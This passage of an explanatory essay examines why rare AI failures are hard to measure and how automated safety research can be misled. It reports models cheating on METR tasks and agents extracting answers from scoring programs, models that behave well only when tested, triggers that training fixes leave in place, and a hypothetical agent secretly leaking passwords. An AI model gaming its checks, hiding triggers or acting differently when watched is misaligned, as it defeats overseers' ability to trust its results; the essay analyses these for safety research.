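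The argument for the bound splits the total loss into the losses from individual decisions, each measured as if the AI behaved well from then on. Gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks by many small adjustments, is known to keep such a sum within the bound when the training problem is convex (roughly, when it has no false optimum to get stuck in). Training a neural network is not convex, so Christiano has only a heuristic argument that where gradient descent falls short of the best model, it should hinder well-behaved and badly behaved models alike.

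All of this assumes that someone can tell how good each decision was. Christiano chose the low-stakes case to isolate the problem of judging decisions, so low-stakes work avoids the difficulty of rare failures but still lacks good measures. In Christiano's example of a low-stakes world, every large change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. An AI could still do enormous damage there if people didn't understand what the pieces added up to. One commenter on the post thought that existing techniques had already solved the low-stakes problem, though without anything close to a formal proof. That seems more plausible for behaviour that people can judge at a glance than for work they can't check.

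Christiano calls the other part of the alignment problem "handling catastrophes" and says he doesn't quite know how to formulate it. The low-stakes condition already excludes many situations, because it requires that AI systems be unable to corrupt their own training quickly or seize resources from people. The stakes depend as much on a system's surroundings as on the system itself. A coding agent that deletes a database makes a low-stakes mistake if the owner has a backup from an hour ago, but a high-stakes one if that was the only copy.

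### What "never" usually means

People often say that a high-stakes failure must never happen. Usually they would accept some small risk of it, and the size of that risk sets a failure budget:

$$\text{tolerable rate} = \frac{\text{failures we would tolerate}}{\text{opportunities to fail}}.$$

Suppose a company's agents run two million commands a year. With good backups, the company can tolerate two accidental deletions a year, or one per million commands. Without backups, it might accept no more than a 1% chance of a single deletion in the year, or about one deletion per 200 million commands. By the rule of three, it would take 3 million tests without a deletion to support the first rate and 600 million to support the second, and the extra tests would cost much more than backups.

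The tolerable failure rate also depends on how much people use the system. If ten times as many companies adopt the agent and the acceptable total number of failures stays the same, the rate has to fall tenfold. An acceptable model can therefore become unacceptable as its use grows, even if the model doesn't change. An attacker can also choose how many attempts to make. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 attempts may be tolerable among ordinary users, but an attacker whose script makes a million independent attempts will almost certainly trigger it.

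A limit on the expected number of failures doesn't account for how they cluster. An average of one failure a year could mean that one copy of a model goes wrong each year, or that a thousand copies go wrong together in one year out of a thousand, because they are all the same model and meet the same trigger. The second pattern is probably much harder to recover from, and in most years nobody would see anything wrong.

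### Expected harm as an average

If safety comes down to a budget, researchers could try to measure expected harm, which is an average that weights each failure by its harm. In that sense, safety and capability research have the same kind of target. But ordinary sampling can measure some averages well and others very badly, so it may not measure expected harm reliably.

Suppose each use of a system causes a harm of 1 with probability 0.01 and a harm of $10^9$ with probability $10^{-6}$. The true average harm per use is

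$$0.01 \times 1 + 10^{-6} \times 10^9 = 1{,}000.01.$$

A tester runs the system 10,000 times. The chance that the large harm never occurs in these tests is $(1-10^{-6})^{10{,}000}$, or about 99%. If it doesn't occur, the tester sees about 100 small harms and reports an average of about 0.01, which is 100,000 times too low. In nearly all the other cases, the large harm occurs once and the measured average jumps to about 100,000, which is 100 times too high. If many testers repeated the exercise, the mean of their results would approach the true average of about 1,000, but no single tester would get a result close to it.

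The usual error bars don't show this. In the 99% of runs without a large harm, the standard calculation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.008 to 0.012, because it estimates the spread only from the harms that occurred. To measure the true average to within about 10%, the tester would need to see around 100 large harms, which takes 100 million tests.

The tester can do better by accounting for harms that the tests may have missed. After 10,000 tests without a large harm, the rule of three puts the probability of one at no more than about 3 in 10,000. If no harm can exceed $10^9$, the average harm is at most about 300,000. This conclusion is valid, but it leaves a range from 0.01 to 300,000 and depends on knowing how bad the worst outcome could be.

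Benchmark accuracy has no such problem, because each item scores either 0 or 1. A type of question that comes up once in a million uses can change a model's accuracy by at most one part in a million, so missing it in the tests hardly matters. There is no comparable limit on how much one case can add to expected harm, so the fat tails that Navaie attributes to safety are an obstacle even for someone who cares only about averages.

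### Self-driving cars

Driving is a capability, but nobody would call a car good at driving if it killed people more often than human drivers do. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, worked out how much test driving it would take to show that a car meets this standard. In 2013, Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles and 32,719 people died on the roads, or about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. As *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains, the researchers used a binomial calculation with 95% confidence, which is the one behind the rule of three. To rule out a death rate above the human one, the cars would have to drive $n$ miles without killing anyone, where

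$$n \approx \frac{\ln 20}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}.$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years. Even then, the result would show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. Measuring a death rate near the human one to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would occur. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale.

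The robotaxi company Waymo has since driven almost that first distance. In September 2026 it reported 271 million driverless miles with 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). That implies about 185 crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. The difference is too large to be sampling noise, but the human figure is an estimate, and Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) cautions that the results depend on the method of comparison.

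Waymo's 271 million miles are only just enough to support a claim about deaths, and only if there were none, because human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance at the 2013 national rate. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. The national rate may also be wrong for the places where Waymo operates, and the company has changed its software along the way, so the miles were driven by many versions of it.

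Researchers need far less driving to compare rates of ordinary crashes than to compare rates of deaths. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that covered about 50 million miles. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, or about 64 crashes instead of 203. That difference is clear, but human drivers would on average have caused only about half a death over the same distance, so researchers can learn almost nothing about deaths from this study.

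Waymo collected most of this evidence by carrying passengers, which Kalra and Paddock's conclusion allows for. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) had warned that it might be impossible to measure the cars' safety accurately until a great many of them were on the road. It also considered the argument that allowing imperfect cars on the road early might help them improve faster and save more lives overall, although a bad crash could turn the public against the whole industry. A society can make this trade because after a fatal crash it can still investigate, change the software or take the cars off the road.

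### Reliability over long tasks

AI agents need each step to be reliable because errors compound over long tasks. If a task takes 100 steps and every step has to succeed, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the task with probability $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. At 99.9% per step, it completes the task 90% of the time. Tests of single steps would show an improvement of less than one percentage point, even though the agent completes more than twice as many tasks.

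METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this kind of progress with time horizons. Its researchers estimate how long a skilled person takes to do each of more than a hundred software tasks, then fit a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. The longest horizons in METR's data belong to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which read the figures from METR's data file in October 2026, gives about 17.4 hours at 50% and 3.1 hours at 80%, with wide uncertainty ranges of 8.5 to 55 hours and 1.6 to 6.7 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

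The gap between the two horizons shows that the independent-steps calculation is too simple. If fatal errors arrived at a constant rate per hour of work, the 50% horizon would be about 3.1 times the 80% horizon. For the six recent models that Metavert lists, the ratio is between four and ten. Part of the reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent based on the older model GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent fails a task every time, that suggests it lacks a skill, and a handful of attempts will reveal this.

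METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, for reasons that will sound familiar to safety researchers. An accurate figure would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks or a different method could change it a lot. Extending a curve through the two published horizons for Claude Mythos Preview, with task length on a logarithmic scale, would give a 99% horizon of three to four minutes, but that estimate is very fragile. Even the published horizons depend on METR's estimates of how long the tasks take humans. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in those estimates could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though it would hardly change the rate at which they double.

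Reliability seems to be lower on real work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) summarises figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of the time on complex coding for inference, the running of trained models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such company data with extrapolations of METR's trend. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizon for September 2026 was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own work and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. When Naam matched the models, the gaps were smaller but still 33-fold and 41-fold. Naam also considers the objection that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible, which would hold down any agent's success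 rate.

### Errors that long tasks make visible

Capability researchers do have to care about rare errors, and about rarer ones as tasks get harder. But researchers can find these errors by running the tasks. Suppose an agent makes a fatal mistake on one step in 10,000. It will fail about 10% of 1,000-step tasks, so a tester who runs 300 of them can expect 29 failures. The tester can see these failures in the finished work without inspecting all 300,000 steps. An error so rare that it almost never spoils a task of this length doesn't limit the agent's usefulness for such tasks, so researchers can ignore it until they want longer ones.

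An agent can also recover from many of these errors. If its program crashes, it can look for the bug and try again. If an agent with 99% success per step catches and fixes nine out of ten errors, its success rate is effectively 99.9%, and its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. If the task still fails, the user can restart it.

Now suppose the same agent has a one-in-a-billion chance per step of doing something catastrophic, or one in a million per 1,000-step task. The 300 test tasks would have about a one-in-3,300 chance of revealing it, but if customers run ten million tasks a day, it will happen about ten times a day. An error stops mattering for capability once it is rare over the length of a single task, but a catastrophic error must be rare over all the steps in the deployment, and no test before release is that long. A catastrophic action also doesn't have to spoil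 the task. An agent that secretly copies its user's passwords to a stranger can still deliver a working program, and a score based on the program will count the run as a success.

Even for capability, this advantage depends on a scorer that detects wrong work. When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. According to Metavert, the 50% horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. In an earlier METR review of several companies' models, at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate.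 By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

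## What goes wrong when automated search cannot see rare failures?

An automated researcher that works by hill-climbing compares two training methods, keeps the one that gives the safer model, and tries again. It doesn't have to prove that any model is safe. When failures are rare, though, telling which method is safer takes more tests than putting a limit on a failure rate. A search that can't run enough tests ends up choosing between methods on grounds other than safety.

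### The cost of comparing two methods

Suppose two methods produce models that fail at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and a tester runs $n$ independent tests on each. The standard formula for the number of tests per method is

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The 1.96 sets the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real one at 80%. The formula also works for success rates. Distinguishing 60% accuracy from 70% takes about 350 tests per method, while distinguishing a failure rate of one in a million from one in two million takes about 47 million.

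When one rate is half the other and both are small, the formula reduces to about $47/p_1$. Running that many tests on each model should produce about 47 failures from the worse model and 24 from the better one. This is about 16 times as many tests per model as the rule of three requires to show that a single model's failure rate is below $p_1$. Testing 150 candidate methods this thoroughly would take about 7 billion tests. The benchmarks that Chen and colleagues gave their automated researchers had about 200 items each and needed to finish in roughly half an hour.

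*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) examines whether extra training on secure examples made a model's rare failures even rarer. Samples of two thousand outputs from each version typically contained no failures, so they couldn't show whether the failure rate had fallen. Distinguishing the two rates would have taken a few hundred thousand outputs.

Testers can save some effort by giving both models the same items. Only the items on which the models disagree then carry information, as *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains. If the models disagree on a share $d$ of the items and differ in accuracy by $\delta$, the number of items needed is about

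$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,d}{\delta^2}.$$

If the two methods have accuracies of 60% and 70% and disagree on one item in five, this gives about 160 items instead of 350 per method. For the rare failure, the best case is that the safer model fails only on items where the other model also fails. The models then disagree on one item in two million, and the tester still needs about 16 million items.

Sampling several responses to each question can also make a test more sensitive. In a worked example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), going from one response to ten reduces the smallest difference that the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. This works for ordinary benchmarks, but repeating the questions won't reveal a rare failure that none of them can trigger.

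Small samples also hide fairly large changes in ordinary abilities. Chen and colleagues tested whether their safer models had lost other skills, using 200 or 300 questions from each of three capability benchmarks. With so few questions, a model failed only if its score dropped by more than about 11 to 13 points. All ten winning models passed, even though all ten got worse at following detailed instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

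A company whose models are used a billion times a day could compare two methods on real traffic, where 47 million uses take little more than an hour. It would have to notice the failures and know how many people used each model and for what. Raw incident counts mean little without that information, as *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out. More importantly, users would suffer the failures, so this is an option only when the stakes are low.

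### Choosing among clean results

Suppose an automated researcher produces 150 candidate methods and runs 520 tests from an ordinary benchmark on the model each one gives. If every model fails on average once in 1,000 uses, each has a 59% chance of passing all 520 tests, so about 89 will show no failures and 61 will show at least one. All 150 are equally safe, so this difference is due to chance. The score also gives no way to rank the 89, because they all have the same clean result.

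Suppose instead that one of the 150 models is ten times safer than the rest. It will probably pass the tests, but so will about 89 others. A researcher who picks at random from the models that pass will choose the safer one about one time in 94, compared with one in 150 without testing.

An automated researcher usually follows a rule when it chooses among methods that showed no failures in testing. If it keeps a change only when the safety score rises, it stops at the first method with a perfect score, because no later method can score higher. If it also measures other things, such as helpfulness or training cost, it picks the method that does best on those. Both rules are reasonable when the remaining failures don't matter, but neither favors the safer method.

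The scoring rule in Chen and colleagues' experiments shows the problem in its plainest form. A method's score on each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that it achieves,

$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}},$$

where the baseline is the untrained model's score and 1 is perfect. If the untrained model already has a perfect score, this is zero divided by zero. The experimenters avoided such cases by using only benchmarks on which the untrained model scored below 0.9. They list rare failures among the problems that their approach doesn't yet address, since an agent has nothing to hill-climb against.

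Even when failures are fairly common, a test with few samples per prompt may not distinguish well between models. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) took three samples per prompt and scored the results by category, as benchmarks usually do. All the models looked broadly safe, although one failed about 32% of the time and three others between 7% and 11%.

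### The best of many noisy scores

A search that tries many methods will also overstate its best method's score. Suppose 150 methods all produce models whose true score is 80%, and each is tested on a different random set of 200 items. Individual scores will typically be off by about 2.8 points in either direction, and the best of the 150 will score around 87% even though it is no better than the rest. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their best result, the maximum of roughly 150 noisy scores, is too high for this reason.

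This simple calculation can exaggerate the effect. In a study of automated model selection, *Winning by Peeking* (2026), the bias grew with the number of candidates but reached only 0.27 points, about a fifth of the 1.30 that a similar formula allowed. All the candidates had taken the same test, so an easy set of items raised every score alike and gave none of them an advantage. (Part of the gap arose because the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.)

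Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula that allows for such shared luck. Let $s$ be the spread of the candidates' true scores and $e$ the spread of the measurement error that is specific to each candidate. When the highest-scoring of $K$ candidates wins, its measured gain is too high on average by

$$(1-h)\,\sqrt{s^2+e^2}\;\kappa_K, \qquad h = \frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2},$$

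where $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. The quantity $h$ is the share of the winner's apparent lead over its rivals that is real.

For a common failure, $h$ can be high. If the candidates' failure rates are around 20% and truly differ by about 5 points, 520 tests give an $h$ of about 0.89, so most of the winner's lead is real. If the rates are around 0.1% and truly differ by about 0.03 points, the same number of tests gives an $h$ of about 0.04, so the winner's lead is almost entirely luck, even though the true rates differ proportionally more.

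Hu and Tang ran a loop in which small language models rewrote their own instructions for classifying text and solving maths problems. The loop kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small selection set, and Hu and Tang measured real progress on 600 held-out items. The final score on the selection set was 13 to 20 points above held-out accuracy when the set had 16 items, and 1 to 5 points above when it had 256. When a newer model started from instructions that were already good, the score on 16 selection items rose by 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on one and didn't change on the other.

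A loop like this can even make performance steadily worse. Hu and Tang prove that this can happen when every proposed change is slightly harmful and each round uses fresh test items. Noise sometimes makes a harmful change look good, and each time the loop keeps the change and records a gain while true performance falls. The condition is plausible, since after the first rewrite only 4% to 39% of later rewrites were real improvements. But the decline that appeared in one early experiment did not recur in the larger pre-registered study. On one task the loops made real gains of up to 24 points, though reported gains can exceed real ones even when a loop makes progress.

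The usual remedy for an inflated score is a held-out test. Scoring the first and the latest instructions on just 64 unused items removed the average bias, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. But a held-out test made of a few hundred more ordinary items is no more likely than the original test to reveal a rare failure. It also stops being held out once the researcher can use it to choose between results. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) gave The AI Scientist v2, an automated research system, sets of results in which good test scores went with poor training scores. The system's choices shifted towards the results with good test scores. An agent can also exploit noise in the scores on purpose, as some of Chen and colleagues' agents did by resubmitting an unchanged method.

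### When the wrong method wins

Suppose a model gives harmful advice in 5% of ordinary conversations and also has a rare trigger that makes it sabotage the user's work. Method A cuts the harmful advice to 1% but leaves the trigger in place, while Method B cuts it to 2% and removes the trigger. If no test item contains the trigger, the benchmark measures only the harmful advice, so an automated researcher keeps A. With 520 items, A scores better nearly nine times in ten, and a larger benchmark of the same kind would make A even more likely to score better.

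Whether A is the wrong choice depends on how much harm the sabotage does. Suppose one piece of harmful advice does 1 unit of harm, and the trigger comes up once in a million uses and causes sabotage that does 100,000 units. The expected harm per use is then 0.15 for the original model, 0.11 after method A and 0.02 after method B. If the sabotage did only 1,000 units of harm, A would be better, at 0.011 compared with 0.02 for B.

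In this example, the search misses the rare failure but doesn't make it worse. Method A still improves on the original model, and the loss is that the search passed over B. More generally, if a method's score is unrelated to its effect on rare failures, the highest-scoring method is on average no more dangerous than the methods it beat, because choosing by score is like choosing at random with respect to those failures.

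Rare failures can become more common as changes accumulate, because a search loop builds on every change it keeps. If each of 35 changes has a 2% chance of introducing a new rare failure, there is about an even chance that at least one does. The agent has no reason to undo that change, because the failure doesn't show up in the score.

Sometimes the change that raises the score also causes the hidden failure. A method might raise its score by teaching a model to recognise tests and behave well only during them. When Chen and colleagues applied their approach to larger models, they rejected methods that made the models more aware of being tested. This precaution is sensible, but its effectiveness is limited by how well testers can measure that awareness.

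The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak version, in which pushing the measure ever higher stops helping the real goal, from a strong version, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the version that applies depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed, and that long tails, meaning rare but enormous gaps, favour the strong version. A benchmark that misses rare catastrophes has a gap of this kind. Their proof assumed that the gap is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped that assumption and found that when neither the goal nor the gap has a long tail, dependence between them does not change the kind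 of effect. These results describe what happens as optimisation becomes extreme, so they are a weak guide to a search that tries 150 methods.

Experiments on language models show that fixes for misbehavior can leave a trigger for it in place, and in one case a fix created one. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied models that had learned to misbehave broadly after training on one narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code. Developers can suppress this by mixing harmless data into the training set. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, the older model GPT-4o misbehaved in less than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions, but in 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer in a format that resembled code.

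Another of their experiments used training examples that matched the biography of Adolf Hitler, all with an unusual formatting instruction. Models trained on these examples claimed to be Hitler in 31% of responses when asked their name in that format. The proposed fix, called inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the training examples that makes the odd behaviour look requested, in this case "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of ten models trained this way claimed to be Hitler at most 1% of the time when the test prompt left out that instruction, but close to 100% of the time when it was included. A search that tested models only without the instruction would have given the fix a high score.

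The effect was narrower with a different inoculation instruction, where only prompts very similar to that instruction brought the behaviour back. Dubiński and colleagues also found that their fixes often reduced misbehaviour even when the trigger was present, and they consider these methods useful for developers who know the methods' limits.

### Confident but wrong safety assessments

Someone has to decide whether a model is safe enough to deploy. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a process in which each generation of AI agents helps to study the next. The process produces an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent isn't secretly pursuing its own aims. They argue that this estimate could be confidently wrong even if every agent is trying to help.

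Their argument starts from judgements that have no clear standard of correctness and that people tend to get wrong, such as how much an experiment on a small, deliberately flawed model reveals about a far more capable one. Seemingly routine work also requires many such judgements. An agent that looks for misbehaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test situation and how to read an ambiguous transcript. If people train the agent by rating its judgements, it will learn the raters' mistakes.

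Training on human approval also changes which errors remain. Suppose an agent's reports contain 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. They catch 74 errors and miss 26. If training then removes 90% of the obvious errors but none of the subtle ones, the reviewers will catch about 9 errors, 88% fewer, and miss about 19, only 28% fewer. The work has improved, but much less than it appears to the reviewers. The result would be worse if the agent also learned to turn obvious errors into subtle ones.

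Agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would think to check for. Bowkis and colleagues describe an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", so the model under study can tell that it is in a test. A reviewer might notice that, but models can pick up much fainter clues about who wrote a text. If agents start to design the safety measures, a flaw in one measure will affect all the research that uses it.

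Even if every study reports its uncertainty correctly, the strength of their combined evidence depends on whether their errors are independent. Suppose three lines of evidence indicate that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If they are independent, all three are wrong 0.1% of the time. If they are fully correlated, all three are wrong 10% of the time. Partial correlation is nearly as bad. If half of each one's risk comes from a shared assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, all three are wrong about 5% of the time. Adding seven more studies that rely on the same assumption would hardly change that figure, whereas ten independent studies would all be wrong only once in ten billion times. Aircraft engineers had the same problem when separately written versions of a program failed together.

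Researchers may not know which assumptions their studies share. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that all depend on one theory of how a model's character forms. Shared assumptions can also fail suddenly. For instance, if a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every study that had ruled this out fails at once. Kaur calculates the weight of a single test result and leaves combining results to work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

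Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies, and neither is ready. Developers could train agents on research tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over to tasks they can't check. Or they could break a hard judgement into easier ones, but existing methods don't provide a way to recombine uncertain answers that depend on each other. A more modest suggestion is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new experiments, so that people have less to review and there are fewer hidden links.

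### Automation collapse

According to an earlier argument called "automation collapse", people save less work than it seems by letting an AI agent invent a safety method and looking only at how the resulting models perform in tests. They still need a reason to believe that the tests would catch an unsafe model, just as they would need a reason to believe that a method they designed themselves works. That reason has to cover the agent, everything it can do during its experiments, and the tests. Anyone who can explain why this whole arrangement is safe has in effect written a safety method by hand, with AI filling in the details, so the plan to automate the design has "collapsed" into the ordinary plan of having people do it.

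The A/B example shows why test scores can't supply the missing reason. Someone who sees that method A has a failure rate of 1% still doesn't know whether the tests would have exposed a trigger, and can't find out from another score on the same tests. One proposal is to limit how hard the agent searches so that its scores stay trustworthy, but then people need an argument about how much searching is safe. They could also check the agent's reasoning along with its results, if they can follow it.

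Automated research could still be useful if this argument is right, because even a collapsed plan could be much faster than human work. The argument's proponents ask only that such a plan receive the same scrutiny, and they suggest looking for a simpler plan that rests on the same reasoning. For example, if agents can reliably construct situations that expose misbehaviour, developers could train one model to attack another and skip the open-ended search. For common, low-stakes failures, the collapse matters little, because hardly anyone would dispute that the tests would reveal the problem.

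### What human researchers share

Much of this also applies to human researchers. They need the same 47 million tests to compare such rare failure rates, and if they look only at the benchmark, they will prefer method A. They also need a reason to trust their tests, whoever designed the method. Scientists have long reported the best of many scores, but a team that tries five methods exaggerates less than an agent that tries 150. In the example with a true score of 80%, the best of five would show about 83%, compared with 87% for the best of 150.

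People also make systematic errors of judgement, as Bowkis and colleagues accept. Carlsmith is optimistic about how well people judge ordinary experimental science. In reply, a reader gave an example in which one measurement rested on a false assumption. The reader argued that in practice nobody would have stated the assumption or even noticed making it, and that at least some alignment experiments probably don't measure what the researchers think they measure.

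Automation matters mainly because of its scale and the similarity of the agents. Human researchers also learn to please reviewers, but they are not trained directly on thousands of rated examples, as models are. Copies of one model are likely to share blind spots that would vary at least somewhat among people. Using models from several developers might help, although those models have learned from much of the same text. Agents also produce so many results that reviewers have less time for each one.

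Some features of automated research make errors easier to find or avoid. Chen and colleagues required their agents to describe every method before seeing its results, and had another model check that the code matched the description. Few human laboratories document their failed attempts so thoroughly. Agents can also easily repeat an experiment, which reduces random error but not a shared mistake. Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect AI errors to be harder to find, but do not measure how much harder. They propose an experiment in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team, with AI assistance, tries to find them. Adding papers with real human errors to the collection would allow a direct comparison of how hard the two kinds of error are to find.

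## What have automated safety researchers achieved so far?

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind defined scores for several safety problems and let AI agents search for methods that raised those scores. Anthropic's agents beat the human attempts they competed with, and Google DeepMind's agents roughly matched theirs. Ordinary tests could detect every failure the agents were trying to reduce.

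### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may one day have to train AI systems that are better than they are at the task. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak AI model stands in for the human trainer. The weak model labels training examples, making many mistakes, and a stronger model learns from the labels. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked nine agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to find methods that make the strong model as good as it would be with correct labels.

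They optimised a quantity called performance gap recovered (PGR). If the weak teacher has accuracy $a_w$, the strong model trained on correct labels has accuracy $a_s$, and the strong model trained by the new method has accuracy $a$, then

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{a - a_w}{a_s - a_w}.$$

A method scores 0 if it only matches the teacher's accuracy and 1 if it matches the accuracy from training on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and training on correct labels would give 80% accuracy, a method that reaches 75% scores 0.75.

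The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. Each agent worked separately but could read the others' findings and code. The agents started from different, loosely worded research directions, which seems to have helped, because a team without assigned directions soon converged on a few ideas and improved more slowly.

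One of their methods, which scored 0.78, estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong. It bases this estimate on the teacher's confidence and the strong model's predictions before training. It then trains the strong model on the corrected labels and repeats the estimate with the improved model.

It is less clear how well such methods work on other tasks and models. Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' ideas on two new tasks, checking maths solutions and checking computer programs. The highest-scoring idea worked on both. The other worked on maths but failed on programs, because it relied on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much worse for programs. They also tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, where it improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues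 suspect that they extracted the model's opinions badly and that a better way of extracting them might make the method work. But they say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the data and models the agents started with.

The 0.97 is probably too high, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. They exploited this in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. Some trained many copies of a model with different random seeds, kept the luckiest, and used it to train the next generation. Agents also extracted correct answers from the scoring program. For each of the five test items it was least sure of, an agent changed its prediction, resubmitted everything and checked whether the score went up, which revealed the right label.

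On the maths task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem is often correct, so it could label solutions without using the teacher or the student. On the programming task, agents worked out which solutions came from the same AI model and which of these groups were usually right, or they ran the programs. Because of these shortcuts, Wen and colleagues used only the chat task for the search. Limiting submissions would have stopped agents from misusing the scoring program only if the limit had been very strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work.

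Testing on held-out data did not reliably expose the shortcuts either, because such a test can catch a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working on the new data. Some methods that exploited patterns in the maths and programming data also scored well on the different problems that Wen and colleagues had held out.

PGR is also based on average accuracy, so rare mistakes hardly affect it, however harmful they are.

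### Ten common failures

A few months later, Chen and colleagues designed their experiment to prevent some of these tricks. Their agents, which ran on the newer Claude Opus 4.8, submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions and never saw the test items. The ten failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training). For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to two days on a small model with two to seven billion parameters.

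The agents had to improve three to five benchmarks at once. If a method closes a share $c_i$ of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score on benchmark $i$, its overall score on $k$ benchmarks is the geometric mean

$$(c_1 c_2 \cdots c_k)^{1/k}.$$

A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scores 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53%.

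Using several benchmarks mattered because gains on one transferred poorly to others. When one team optimized for a single benchmark for prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads), its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third. Chen and colleagues repeated this on a larger scale using three teams of eight agents, with each team optimizing for a different jailbreak benchmark. All three teams improved on their own benchmark, but the average change on the benchmarks they hadn't seen was close to zero.

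With several benchmarks, the gains did carry over. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark, and the methods selected for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The held-out benchmarks used new topics, situations or formats, but Chen and colleagues deliberately chose ones that test the same mechanism. For example, a fix for lying under pressure had to work in new high-pressure situations, but it didn't have to stop a model from lying when told to.

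Chen and colleagues also ran audits with Petri, a tool in which an AI model invents a situation and talks to the model under test for up to five turns. A judge rates the worst thing the tested model did, from 1 (safe) to 10. The reported result is the average of these ratings over many conversations, much as robust accuracy is an average over test items.

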